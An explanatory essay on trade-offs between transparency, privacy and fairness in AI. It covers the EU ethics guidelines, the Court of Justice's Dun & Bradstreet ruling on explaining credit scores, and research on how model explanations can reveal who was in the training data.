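# Why transparency, privacy and equal treatment conflict in AI systems

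## What the principles require and when they conflict

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published dozens of lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them after 2016. A principle here is a general value that an AI system should respect, such as privacy. The lists apply to systems as different as credit scores, diagnostic tools and chatbots, and nearly all the lists say that a system should respect several values at once.

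One of the best-known lists is European. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission had appointed, presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. A first draft had drawn more than 500 comments in a public consultation. The guidelines are not law. They describe how to build AI that deserves trust, by which the group meant AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements:

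- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data and look after its quality.
- **Transparency:** the data, the system and the business model are open to view.
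- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not harm the environment.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the results, outsiders can audit the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

In July 2020, after a pilot phase, the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers fill in themselves.

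### Transparency, privacy and fairness in detail

Under the transparency requirement, developers should make it possible to trace how a result came about. They should explain decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. The requirement covers both transparency and explanation, but either can be provided without the other. Transparency is openness about a system's data, design, performance and use. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of how the system reached a particular result. A bank could publish the error rate of its credit model without telling a rejected applicant why they were turned down. It could also tell the applicant that a large card debt lowered the score, and keep everything else about the model secret.

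Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) point out in *Implementing Responsible AI* that developers sometimes use the two words as synonyms. They add that an explanation in the strictest sense would be a mathematical account of every step from input to output. For a neural network with millions of parameters, such an account exists, but hardly anyone could interpret it. Developers therefore offer partial explanations. One method is to build a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates the complicated one and explain that instead, but the surrogate's reasoning may differ from the original's.

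The privacy requirement covers respect for privacy, data protection and what the group called data governance, which means maintaining the quality and integrity of data and controlling who has access to it. Data protection is the set of legal rules for handling information about identifiable people. In the EU these rules come chiefly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR is strictest about "special categories" of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

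Engineers often use "privacy" more narrowly, to mean keeping sensitive information from leaking out of a dataset or a trained model. Deleting names is often not enough, because someone with other data may be able to work out who the records describe. A stronger method, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a result. Developers usually meet this limit by adding random noise to the data, the model or its output.

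The fairness requirement, the broadest of the three, is that developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible regardless of disability, and involve the people affected throughout a system's life. It covers at least three ideas. Equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone, whatever group they belong to. Inclusion means designing or adjusting a system so that it serves disadvantaged or under-represented groups as well as it serves others, which may require treating them differently. Group fairness means that some statistical measure, such as an error rate, should be equal between groups.

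An invented example shows how these principles differ. Suppose a firm tests two versions of a face-matching system on 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Version A wrongly rejects 1% of the majority and 5% of the minority, which makes 9 + 5 = 14 errors. Version B wrongly rejects 2% of each group, which makes 18 + 2 = 20 errors. Version A is more accurate overall, but only version B satisfies group fairness. Equal treatment favours neither, since each version applies one rule to everybody. Inclusion would favour a third option, such as collecting more photographs of minority faces to reduce version A's 5% error rate.

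Sanderson and colleagues would call version A fairer under "individual fairness", which they describe as equal treatment across individuals and measure by overall accuracy. Overall accuracy captures equal treatment only loosely, because a model can be right about most people and still apply a harsher rule to a few.

### Agreement on the values, and their move into law

The European list is typical. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines and counted how many mentioned each value. No value appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

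Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten such reviews and found that the principles on which they converge match the seven EU requirements. The match is imperfect because professional responsibility also scored highly but has no requirement of its own. The ten reviews are also not independent findings, since people who write such lists read each other's work. For example, the review by Jobin and colleagues is one of the ten, and it includes the EU guidelines among its 84 documents.

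The documents also agree less than one would think from the counts. Those that called for transparency differed widely on whether developers should disclose source code, the use of data, the limits of the system, or only the fact that AI is in use. Many of the fairness documents asked for more complete and diverse data, while privacy documents suggested collecting less. Jobin and colleagues singled out this contrast and thought it hard to reconcile gathering ever larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias with giving individuals more control over their own data.

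Some of these values are now legal requirements in the EU. The GDPR already protected personal data when the expert group wrote, and older directives banned discrimination at work on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin. The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, added rules specific to AI. For example, providers of chatbots must ensure users know they are talking to a machine, and providers of "high-risk" systems must examine their training data for bias. A developer who cannot meet two demands together may therefore face a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

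### What the guidelines advise when requirements collide

The expert group acknowledged that tensions between the requirements may make trade-offs inevitable, and it set out a procedure for handling them. Developers should identify the interests and values at stake. If these conflict, they should acknowledge the trade-off openly and assess the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. They should explain and document their choice. Whoever decides must answer for the decision and keep reviewing it, so that the system can be changed if the choice turns out badly. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from an EU-funded project on data protection in research, repeats the group's passage on trade-offs almost word for word.

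If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This rule covers development as well as use, and the words "in that form" leave room for a redesign. How strict the rule is depends on the word "acceptable", which the passage does not define. The passage also does not rank the seven requirements, so two careful teams could follow every step and reach opposite results. It leaves the decision to the people responsible for the system, who are seldom the ones harmed by the trade-off. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) addresses the separate problem of who ought to decide by distinguishing the roles of society, organisations and individual team members.

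### Strict, practical and legal conflicts

A few months before the final guidelines appeared, four researchers at the University of Cambridge argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup et al., 2019) that AI ethics should focus mainly on conflicts of this kind. They drew on medical ethics, which has worked with a short list of principles for decades. They noted that even the strongest defenders of that list accept that it cannot guide action without some account of how to balance principles that conflict. Most lists of AI principles lacked such an account. People who disagree deeply about what is fair can all sign a statement in favour of fairness, but signing it only postpones their disagreement.

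The main example comes from a committee of the British House of Lords, which declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors do, and it may not be possible to explain their output in full. Patients might well prefer the more accurate diagnosis. A flat rule removes that choice and obscures the trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

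Whittlestone and colleagues define a tension as any conflict between important values or goals, "whether apparent, contingent or fundamental", in which it appears necessary to give up one to realise the other. They distinguish strict trade-offs, in which nobody can get more of one value without sacrificing some of the other, from practical tensions, which come from the present state of technology or society and which better methods might resolve.

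Strict trade-offs and practical tensions call for different remedies. A strict trade-off forces a choice of priorities, which the paper treats as a political matter. Cost-benefit analysis helps, but its figures can hide value judgements, so the affected public needs a say. A practical tension can also be handled by delaying the system and funding research, though people go without the benefits in the meantime. A team that wants to use current technology now still has to make the trade-off.

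Two of the four tensions that the authors considered most pressing concern the values discussed here. The first is between privacy and autonomy and better public services, which need large amounts of personal data. The second is between more accurate predictions and fair and equal treatment, for instance when a probation officer uses a risk score that works less well for groups with little representative data. The other two are between personalised services and solidarity, and between the convenience of automation and human skills and dignity.

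Their distinction needs one addition for systems that operate under European law. Three terms cover the ground:

- A **strict conflict** exists when no possible design could meet both demands. If one group reoffends more often than another, for example, an imperfect risk score cannot in general both carry the same meaning for each group and produce the same error rates in each.
- A **practical conflict** exists when two demands collide with the data, methods or money at hand but need not always do so. A hospital may find that noise added to protect patients makes its model unreliable for a rare disease, a problem that more patient records could ease.
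- A **legal conflict** exists when two demands collide because of what the law permits or forbids. An employer who wants to check a hiring tool for ethnic bias needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally bars the employer from recording, although the AI Act now lets some developers use such data for this purpose under conditions.

Whittlestone and colleagues might classify the employer's problem under the constraints of present society. It should be classified separately as a legal conflict because engineers cannot remove it by improving the model, but a legislature can by amending the law. A system can also face more than one kind of conflict at once.

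### Ten interactions between principles

Four years later, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu of the Australian research agency CSIRO searched the technical literature for ways such values affect one another. They covered six properties: the three discussed above, explainability (counted separately from transparency), accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is the share of correct classifications, and robustness is the ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions or under deliberate attack. The table condenses their ten entries.

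| Properties | Usual effect on each other | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Varies | Training against attacks tends to raise accuracy with little data and lower it with a lot |
| Accuracy and fairness | Negative | Fairness constraints usually cost some overall accuracy |
| Accuracy and privacy | Mostly negative | Added noise and smaller datasets lower accuracy |
| Accuracy and explainability | Often negative | Models that people can interpret may predict less well |
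| Fairness and robustness | Varies | Defences against attack can widen gaps between groups; in text classifiers, resistance to word swaps can narrow them |
| Fairness and privacy | Mostly negative | Differential privacy tends to cost small groups more accuracy |
| Fairness and transparency | Mostly positive | Openness exposes unfair results, but can also help people game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Positive | A single training method can provide both |
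| Transparency and explainability | Positive | Records kept for explanation can also serve for disclosure |
| Transparency against privacy and robustness | Negative | Published details help attackers identify people or make the system fail |

The values also support each other. A team that documents its model well enough to explain it already has much of the information it needs to disclose, and disclosure puts pressure on the team to fix unfair results.

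The negative entries record what researchers have observed with existing methods, which does not establish that any of the conflicts is strict. For fairness and privacy, Sanderson and colleagues themselves cite work showing that specially built models can be approximately fair under differential privacy. In their most sweeping entry, they report that fairness measures never improve accuracy. But accuracy here means agreement with the labels in the test data. If those labels record the biased decisions of past officials, a model that departs from them may produce better decisions despite a lower accuracy score.

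When transparency conflicts with another principle, the authors suggest disclosing different amounts to different audiences. A developer can withhold details from the public, where a fraudster or data thief might use them, and show them to an auditor whom both sides trust. The people the system judges then have to rely on the auditor's word.

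## Explaining a credit score without exposing other people's data

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit-scoring company that made the assessment, how it had reached that result. The company sent her a score, but it showed very good credit standing. The company also stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

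The dispute over what else she could demand eventually reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien), decided on 27 February 2025, addresses how much a company must tell people about an automated decision, and what should happen if a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. On the second question, the GDPR gives CK the right to learn how the company had used her data, but it also gives other customers the right to keep their records from her.

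### Who has to explain a score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15, the right of access, lets people see the data a company holds about them. If the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

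On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan application after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in outline, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Credit agencies had argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them because they only calculate a score, and the bank or phone operator decides. If the Court had accepted this, nobody would have had to explain anything useful to the applicant, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

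The Court had paused CK's case until it ruled in SCHUFA. The Vienna court that had referred the case did not withdraw its questions afterwards, because the SCHUFA ruling settled who must explain a score but not what the explanation must contain.

### What CK would need to check the explanation

The Austrian data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about her credit score, and the company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the company considered the score's calculation logic and exact data sources to be secret. On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR because it had neither explained the score nor properly justified withholding an explanation. That decision became final. The company told CK nothing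 new after the ruling, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, concluded that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court of Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the company owed her.

The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that the company had used as factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
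- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the ages that count as one age band.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that these answers were true, so the company should add a list of scorings calculated by the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after.

A customer's own record might not be enough to check a company's explanation of her credit score. In an invented example, the score is a weighted average of two factors, age and address, each worth up to 100 points, and the company says it weights them equally. A customer who receives 60 points for each factor would score 60 under any weighting, so she cannot tell whether the company is telling the truth. Suppose she can also see that another customer received 90 points for age, 30 for address and a score of 42. Equal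 weights would have given that person 60, so the company's explanation is false. The score of 42 fits only if age counts for 20% and address for 80%, since 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42.

Working out a formula with more factors takes more records. If the formula has ten unknown weights, one person's record gives only one equation, and countless sets of weights would satisfy it. A company could therefore make up a formula afterwards to fit the one score it has to justify.

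The Vienna court took this risk seriously because it saw clear signs that the company had told CK something untrue. It argued that if she couldn't check, any company could answer with incorrect information, and the right of access would be worthless. But each row that would help her check contains another person's personal details and credit score. Removing the names would do little to protect these people.

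The conflict between CK's explanation and other people's privacy is practical rather than unavoidable, and it can be reduced. The company could list only the points each person received for each factor, along with the total. CK could then check the weights without seeing anyone's address, though she could not check whether the company had awarded the points correctly. Alternatively, an examiner could run invented applicants through the scoring program. This would expose no real person's data, but it would work only if the company had kept the version it used at the time.

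The second method makes the other problem worse, however. Anyone who can submit enough invented applicants can reconstruct a simple formula, and the formula is what the company wants to keep secret. If CK ran the tests herself, she would learn it. If somebody else ran them, she would have to trust that person's report. (Explanations of machine-learning models can also leak information about the people in the training data, a separate technical problem.)

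### What the Court decided

The Court began with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". In some language versions of the GDPR, the word for "meaningful" mainly means useful or relevant, and in others it mainly means important. The English and German words also suggest that the information should be intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and read the phrase as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a particular result.

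The Court then considered why people need the information. They cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the right to contest would be incomplete without a right to know those reasons. The Court therefore derived "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained such a right, because the word "explanation" appears in its preamble but not in Articles 15 or 22.

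The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough, and an explanation of a simpler surrogate model might not be either. The company must therefore explain to CK why the score it showed her was good when the assessment that went to the phone operator was poor. If it has never given her the assessment that the operator used, she is entitled to that as well.

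The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company cannot avoid this requirement by saying that its calculations are too complicated. The Court suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For instance, a company could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for five years instead of one.

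Such an answer is more useful to most people than the formula on the expert's list, and it reveals less of the company's method. It also gives the company a lot of freedom to choose what to disclose. For example, the company could mention the customer's address but leave out that a man with the same data would have scored higher. The company must enable her to understand which of her data it used, but this limits its freedom only if someone can check the answer.

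If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court took this procedure from its 2023 ruling in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which concerned the use of a building firm's staff records as evidence in a lawsuit. Under that ruling, a judge may examine personal data and then release all or part of it to the other side. Wherever possible, the company should inform the customer in a way that does not infringe anyone else's rights, and the weighing should not leave the customer with no information.

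EU law requires someone to weigh each case, so a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. Section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act was incompatible with this requirement because, as a rule, it denied people access when that would endanger a business or trade secret. Under the Austrian rule, CK's right to an explanation and the company's right to secrecy were in legal conflict, and the Court removed the conflict by ruling out the blanket exception. Companies can still claim that something is a trade secret. EU law protects information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula may well qualify, but a trade secret claim no longer decides by itself whether the person gets access.

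### Trusting someone else to look

The main argument for this arrangement is that the alternatives are worse. If companies decided for themselves what to withhold, they could claim secrecy to hide mistakes or discrimination. If every rejected customer could demand a year of other customers' scorings, anyone who applied for a phone contract might obtain the credit records of many strangers who never agreed to have their data used in someone else's dispute. A data protection authority can examine the withheld information without passing it on. The GDPR lets it obtain any information it needs for its work and binds its staff to secrecy, even after they leave. It can also compare many customers' cases, so it may notice a pattern that no single customer could see.

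However, CK must accept the result of a check that she cannot repeat, and her own history shows why she might hesitate. The data protection authority and the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had told her too little, but the City Council then found that the same information was enough. An official short of time or technical knowledge could make the same mistake with secret material, and CK would find it much harder to say what was wrong.

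The Vienna court had anticipated this and asked the Court of Justice for the minimum that a person in CK's position must receive if a judge or regulator sees more than she does. Its suggestions included the input data, the influence of each variable on the rating, where the variables came from and the reason for her particular rating. The Court of Justice answered with the general duty to weigh the interests and set no such minimum, so how much she learns will depend on who weighs them.

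EU law already has a procedure that could give CK's side more access. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, a court may restrict who sees confidential documents, but it must give access to at least one person from each party and that party's lawyers, who may not use or disclose what they learn. A court could adapt this to credit scores by letting CK's lawyer or an independent expert examine the formula and the other customers' records under a duty of secrecy. The judgment allows partial disclosure, so it doesn't rule this out. However, more people would see other customers' data, and hardly anyone would pay for an expert over a contract worth 120 euros a year.

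According to a commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' articles, the duty also adds to regulators' work and will probably raise further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority. Regulators could receive thousands of files on the same formula if a company had to send in its material after every request. If the company could wait for a complaint, many customers would give up before making one. The authority might sensibly examine a formula once and reuse its findings, but it would still have to check that the company had applied the formula correctly to each person who complained.

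CK has borne much of the burden so far. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision in her favour and the judgment from Luxembourg, which did not end her case.

### After the judgment

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case went back to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK. Other national courts that face a similar issue must also follow the interpretation, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). heise online's news report on the ruling, *ECJ*, concluded that Austria would have to repeal or amend section 4(6). In *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, Antunes (2025) concluded more broadly that laws and business practices that use trade secrets as an automatic shield should be revised.

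SCHUFA welcomed the judgment and felt it confirmed the agency's own efforts to be more transparent. That reaction may be a sign that the ruling requires only limited disclosure. An agency can explain which data mattered, and how different data would have changed the score, without publishing its formula.

### Proposed changes to the right of access

The law the Court interpreted may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would change the rules on sensitive data and also affect people like CK in two other ways.

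A company may already refuse a request, or charge a fee for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". One change the Commission wanted would extend this to people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Another commentary on Mondaq explains that the company would still have to show abuse, but only to a "reasonable level", and calls the practical impact speculative. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for access by claiming abuse.

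A company might try this argument against someone like CK, since she ultimately wanted a phone contract. She could reply that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest automated decisions, as she was doing. Workers may have more to fear. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. It covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which argues that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

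The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have been more cautious than the Commission. Their draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), treats a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention. CK's conduct resembles neither of the draft's examples of abuse: making a request in the hope of a refusal, so as to demand compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

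Some governments wanted to go further and let companies refuse if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive. The Council presidency opposed this in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to the negotiators. It warned that the lower standard of proof would affect people's ability to exercise their rights, did not match the latest rulings of the Court of Justice and could lead companies to apply the rule differently. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position member states adopted on 21 October 2026 includes changes meant to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests.

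The Commission would also change Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would set out when companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. In CK's case, for example, it would not have mattered whether an employee could have assessed her just as well. EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in credit, employment and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

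This change may not survive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states had dropped it from an early compromise draft, and the presidency's June list of GDPR simplifications does not mention it. But the member states kept negotiating until October, and the European Parliament has not yet taken a position.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy. Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions cannot negotiate a final text until it does. Until a new law takes effect, companies owe their customers the explanation that the Court described in CK's case.

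## Explanations that reveal who was in the training data

Dun & Bradstreet could keep other customers' data out of its explanation to CK by withholding their records. This is harder with a machine-learning model, because the model has learned from past customers' records and an explanation of its behaviour can contain traces of them even if it names nobody.

The best-studied risk is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. The harm depends on what the data was. Membership reveals little if a bank trained its model on everyone who had ever applied for a loan, but if the bank used only customers in debt counselling, it reveals that the person was in counselling. A model that lets outsiders identify people in its training data is also more likely to count as personal data itself under the GDPR, as Ezzeddine,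 Zammar and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanations Leak*.

### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who owes 8,000 euros on her credit cards. The bank could explain the refusal in three ways.

A feature attribution gives each piece of her data a number for how strongly it pushed the result, for example −9 for card debt, +2 for income and +1 for time at her address. Some methods calculate these numbers from the model's gradient, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Others alter the input many times and measure how the output changes. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple surrogate model to the altered cases.

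A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have got the loan if her card debts had been 5,000 euros. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of answer in CK's case.

The bank could also show her the past customers whose records most influenced her result, such as a man with debts of 8,500 euros who never repaid his loan. The bank can measure a record's influence by retraining the model without it and checking how much her result changes. This explanation is easy to understand, but it shows her part of another customer's record.

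### The first experiment

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to examine this risk at length. They used six datasets: shopping histories, Texas hospital stays, records of diabetic patients, US census data and two collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained neural networks on some of the records and tried to tell these "members" from records not used in training. Half the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ran 100 attacks per dataset.

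Their main attack used only an attribution's spread, meaning how far its numbers lie from their average. The loan applicant's numbers (−9, +2 and +1) average −2, and their squared distances from that average add up to 49 + 16 + 9 = 74. Another customer's numbers (−1, 0 and +1) have a spread of only 2. The attack would classify the second customer as a member of the training data.

Training adjusts a model until it is confident about the records it learns from, which pushes the boundary between "yes" and "no" away from them. Far from the boundary, a small change to any input hardly affects the output, so all the attributions are close to zero. A new applicant is more likely to fall near the boundary, where slightly more debt could change the answer and a few attributions are large. Attributions near zero make it more likely that a person was in the training data, but they don't prove it, because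 a model can also be very confident about people whose records it wasn't trained on.

With gradient explanations, the attack worked on the shopping and Texas hospital data but did no better than guessing on the census and diabetes data. This was partly because of overfitting, where a model memorises its training records instead of learning general patterns. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, whereas the census model scored 85% on both. Overfitting alone was not enough for the attack to work. The image models also overfitted badly, but their gradients varied so much from picture to picture that the spread was of little use.

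In tests on artificial data, Shokri and colleagues also found almost no link between attributions and membership in the training data with up to about 100 features, but a clear link with thousands. A credit-scoring model that uses twenty features may therefore leak much less through its attributions than a medical model that uses thousands of diagnosis codes.

The attack failed against LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. This is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the LIME test used small models, and on the shopping data even the gradient attack failed at that size. The paper also suggests that these methods may protect privacy because they probe the model with unrealistic inputs, on which its behaviour means little. If a model has memorised a customer's record, a faithful explanation ought to show it, so faithfulness and privacy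 almost strictly conflict for such a model. The solution is to train a model that memorises less.

Explanations that show influential training records leaked far more. A record often strongly influences its own result, so someone who enters the details of a person in the training data may get that person's record back as the explanation. Showing the five most influential records exposed 21% of the people in the census training data and 63% in the diabetes training data. None of these were false alarms, because the explanation displays the record itself. Repeated queries recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training examples in a set of dog and fish pictures, but less than 5% of the census and diabetes records.

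### How much leaks

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership inference. They concluded that no kind of explanation is always unsafe. The risk depends on which signal leaks, how the attacker obtains it and what the attacker already knows.

Attacks that use counterfactuals vary widely in how well they work. People in the training data, called members, tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so reversing their result takes a larger change. One study in the comparison tested such an attack on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. With one method of generating counterfactuals, the attack caught 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders. In a group of 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, it would flag about 51 members and 10 outsiders. The attacker would miss most members but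 could be fairly sure about the people it flagged. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the same approach performed about as well as guessing.

Ezzeddine and colleagues found a larger effect in recordings of brain activity. Counterfactuals raised the accuracy of their attack from 58% to 77%, although the model used only 14 features. A model with few features can therefore still reveal who was in its training data when its explanations are counterfactuals.

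*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, from tests of 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. It measured the share of training-set members an attack could catch while wrongly flagging one outsider in 1,000. Guessing would catch 0.1%. For seven common methods, an attack in the style of the 2019 experiment caught 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper's own attack caught 0.7% to 43.5%, depending on the method and dataset. For Anchors, which explains a result with if-then rules, it caught 80.8% on traffic-sign images.

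These figures probably overstate the danger. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the stronger attack on non-members that came from a different distribution than the members, so it may have partly learned to tell two kinds of picture apart. When they drew both groups from the same distribution, the attack caught at most 0.52%. A real attacker might sometimes have the easier task, but not when trying to find out which of two similar loan applicants was in a bank's data.

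A successful attack also doesn't prove that the explanation caused the leak. Oksuz and colleagues argue that attackers who see explanations should be compared with the same attackers seeing only the model's predictions. One strong attack on image models kept much of its advantage without the explanations, because that advantage came from its method of repeated queries. In the 2019 experiment, an attacker who knew the model's error on each record learned nothing more from the attributions.

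Besides exposing membership, an attribution may reveal the data of the person who receives it, even if no model was trained on her record. This matters if someone else gets hold of the letter or file. Suppose the bank's model is a weighted sum that subtracts 2 points for every 1,000 euros of card debt, and the average applicant owes 3,500 euros. An exact attribution of −9 then means that the applicant owes 4,500 euros more than average, or 8,000 euros.

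Explanations also make a model easier to copy, which was Dun & Bradstreet's worry about its formula. In one of the studies, a copy of a model that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

### What the defences cost

The easiest defence changes only the explanation, not the model. Ben Hmida and colleagues adjusted the settings of the explanation methods. For methods without settings, they capped extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. According to their summary, this cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%. With LIME, for example, the share of training-set members identified in one image dataset fell from 10.26% to 0.12%.

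Adding noise to the explanations reportedly reduced their usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. But that figure is based on stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gave every loan applicant the same three numbers would be perfectly stable and useless to them. The protection may also be weaker in practice, since an attacker who can request the same explanation many times can average out much of the noise.

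A second defence is to train the model with differential privacy. Its guarantee also covers anything later calculated from the model alone, including explanations, as Manna and Sett (2024) explain in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*. The guarantee is stricter when a number called epsilon is smaller. For a given record, it limits the chance of correctly flagging the record as training data to roughly *e* to the power of epsilon times the chance of flagging it falsely. With an epsilon of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.27%. With an epsilon of 8 and the same false-alarm rate, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection, though the noise added in training may still help in practice.

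In the brain-activity experiment, an epsilon of 10 reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 90%, and an epsilon of 1 reduced it to 82%. On a second task, finding a person's building from Wi-Fi signals, accuracy fell from 100% to 86% and 40%, respectively. The counterfactuals were nearly as good as before, since the changes they described stayed about the same size. But they undid much of the protection. At an epsilon of 3, the attack with counterfactuals was right 79% of the time, about as often as against the unprotected model, probably because the program that produced the counterfactuals had used the original records. The privacy guarantee covers what comes from the privately trained model, but not an explainer that uses the raw data.

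A third defence, regularisation, trains the model to react to members and outsiders in the same way. In *TIER*, Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) hid the most important parts of each training image and penalised the model if its confidence then dropped erratically. The table gives the share of new images that each model classified correctly.

| Image dataset | No defence | Regularisation | Differential privacy (epsilon 100) |
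|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 14% |
| CINIC-10 | 63% | 62% | 32% |
| Traffic signs | 75% | 74% | 26% |

On CIFAR-100, regularisation reduced the attack's accuracy from between 79% and 87% to about 59%, where random guessing would score 50%. Differential privacy reduced it to between 51% and 54%, but the resulting model misclassified about six in seven images. This comparison may understate how well differential privacy can work. Ben Hmida and colleagues used a much stricter epsilon of 10 on the same dataset and reported a loss of only 8%. Sharma and colleagues had just 10,000 training images per model for the larger datasets, and private training usually needs a lot of data.

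Regularisation also made the explanations less faithful. The researchers measured how well the attributions matched what affected the model's output, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 without regularisation and from −0.07 to 0.04 with it. The explanations still looked similar and pointed to the same parts of the picture, so a user would probably not notice the change. But the scores were low even without this defence, so the explanations may have had little faithfulness to lose.

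In all of these cases the developer chooses the explanation, the defence and the acceptable loss. The people in the training data face the privacy risk, often without knowing that the model exists, and the people the model is used to assess are harmed when its predictions or explanations get worse. Most of these conflicts are practical, and more data or a model that memorises less could ease them.

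### Who is exposed, and who gets a worse explanation

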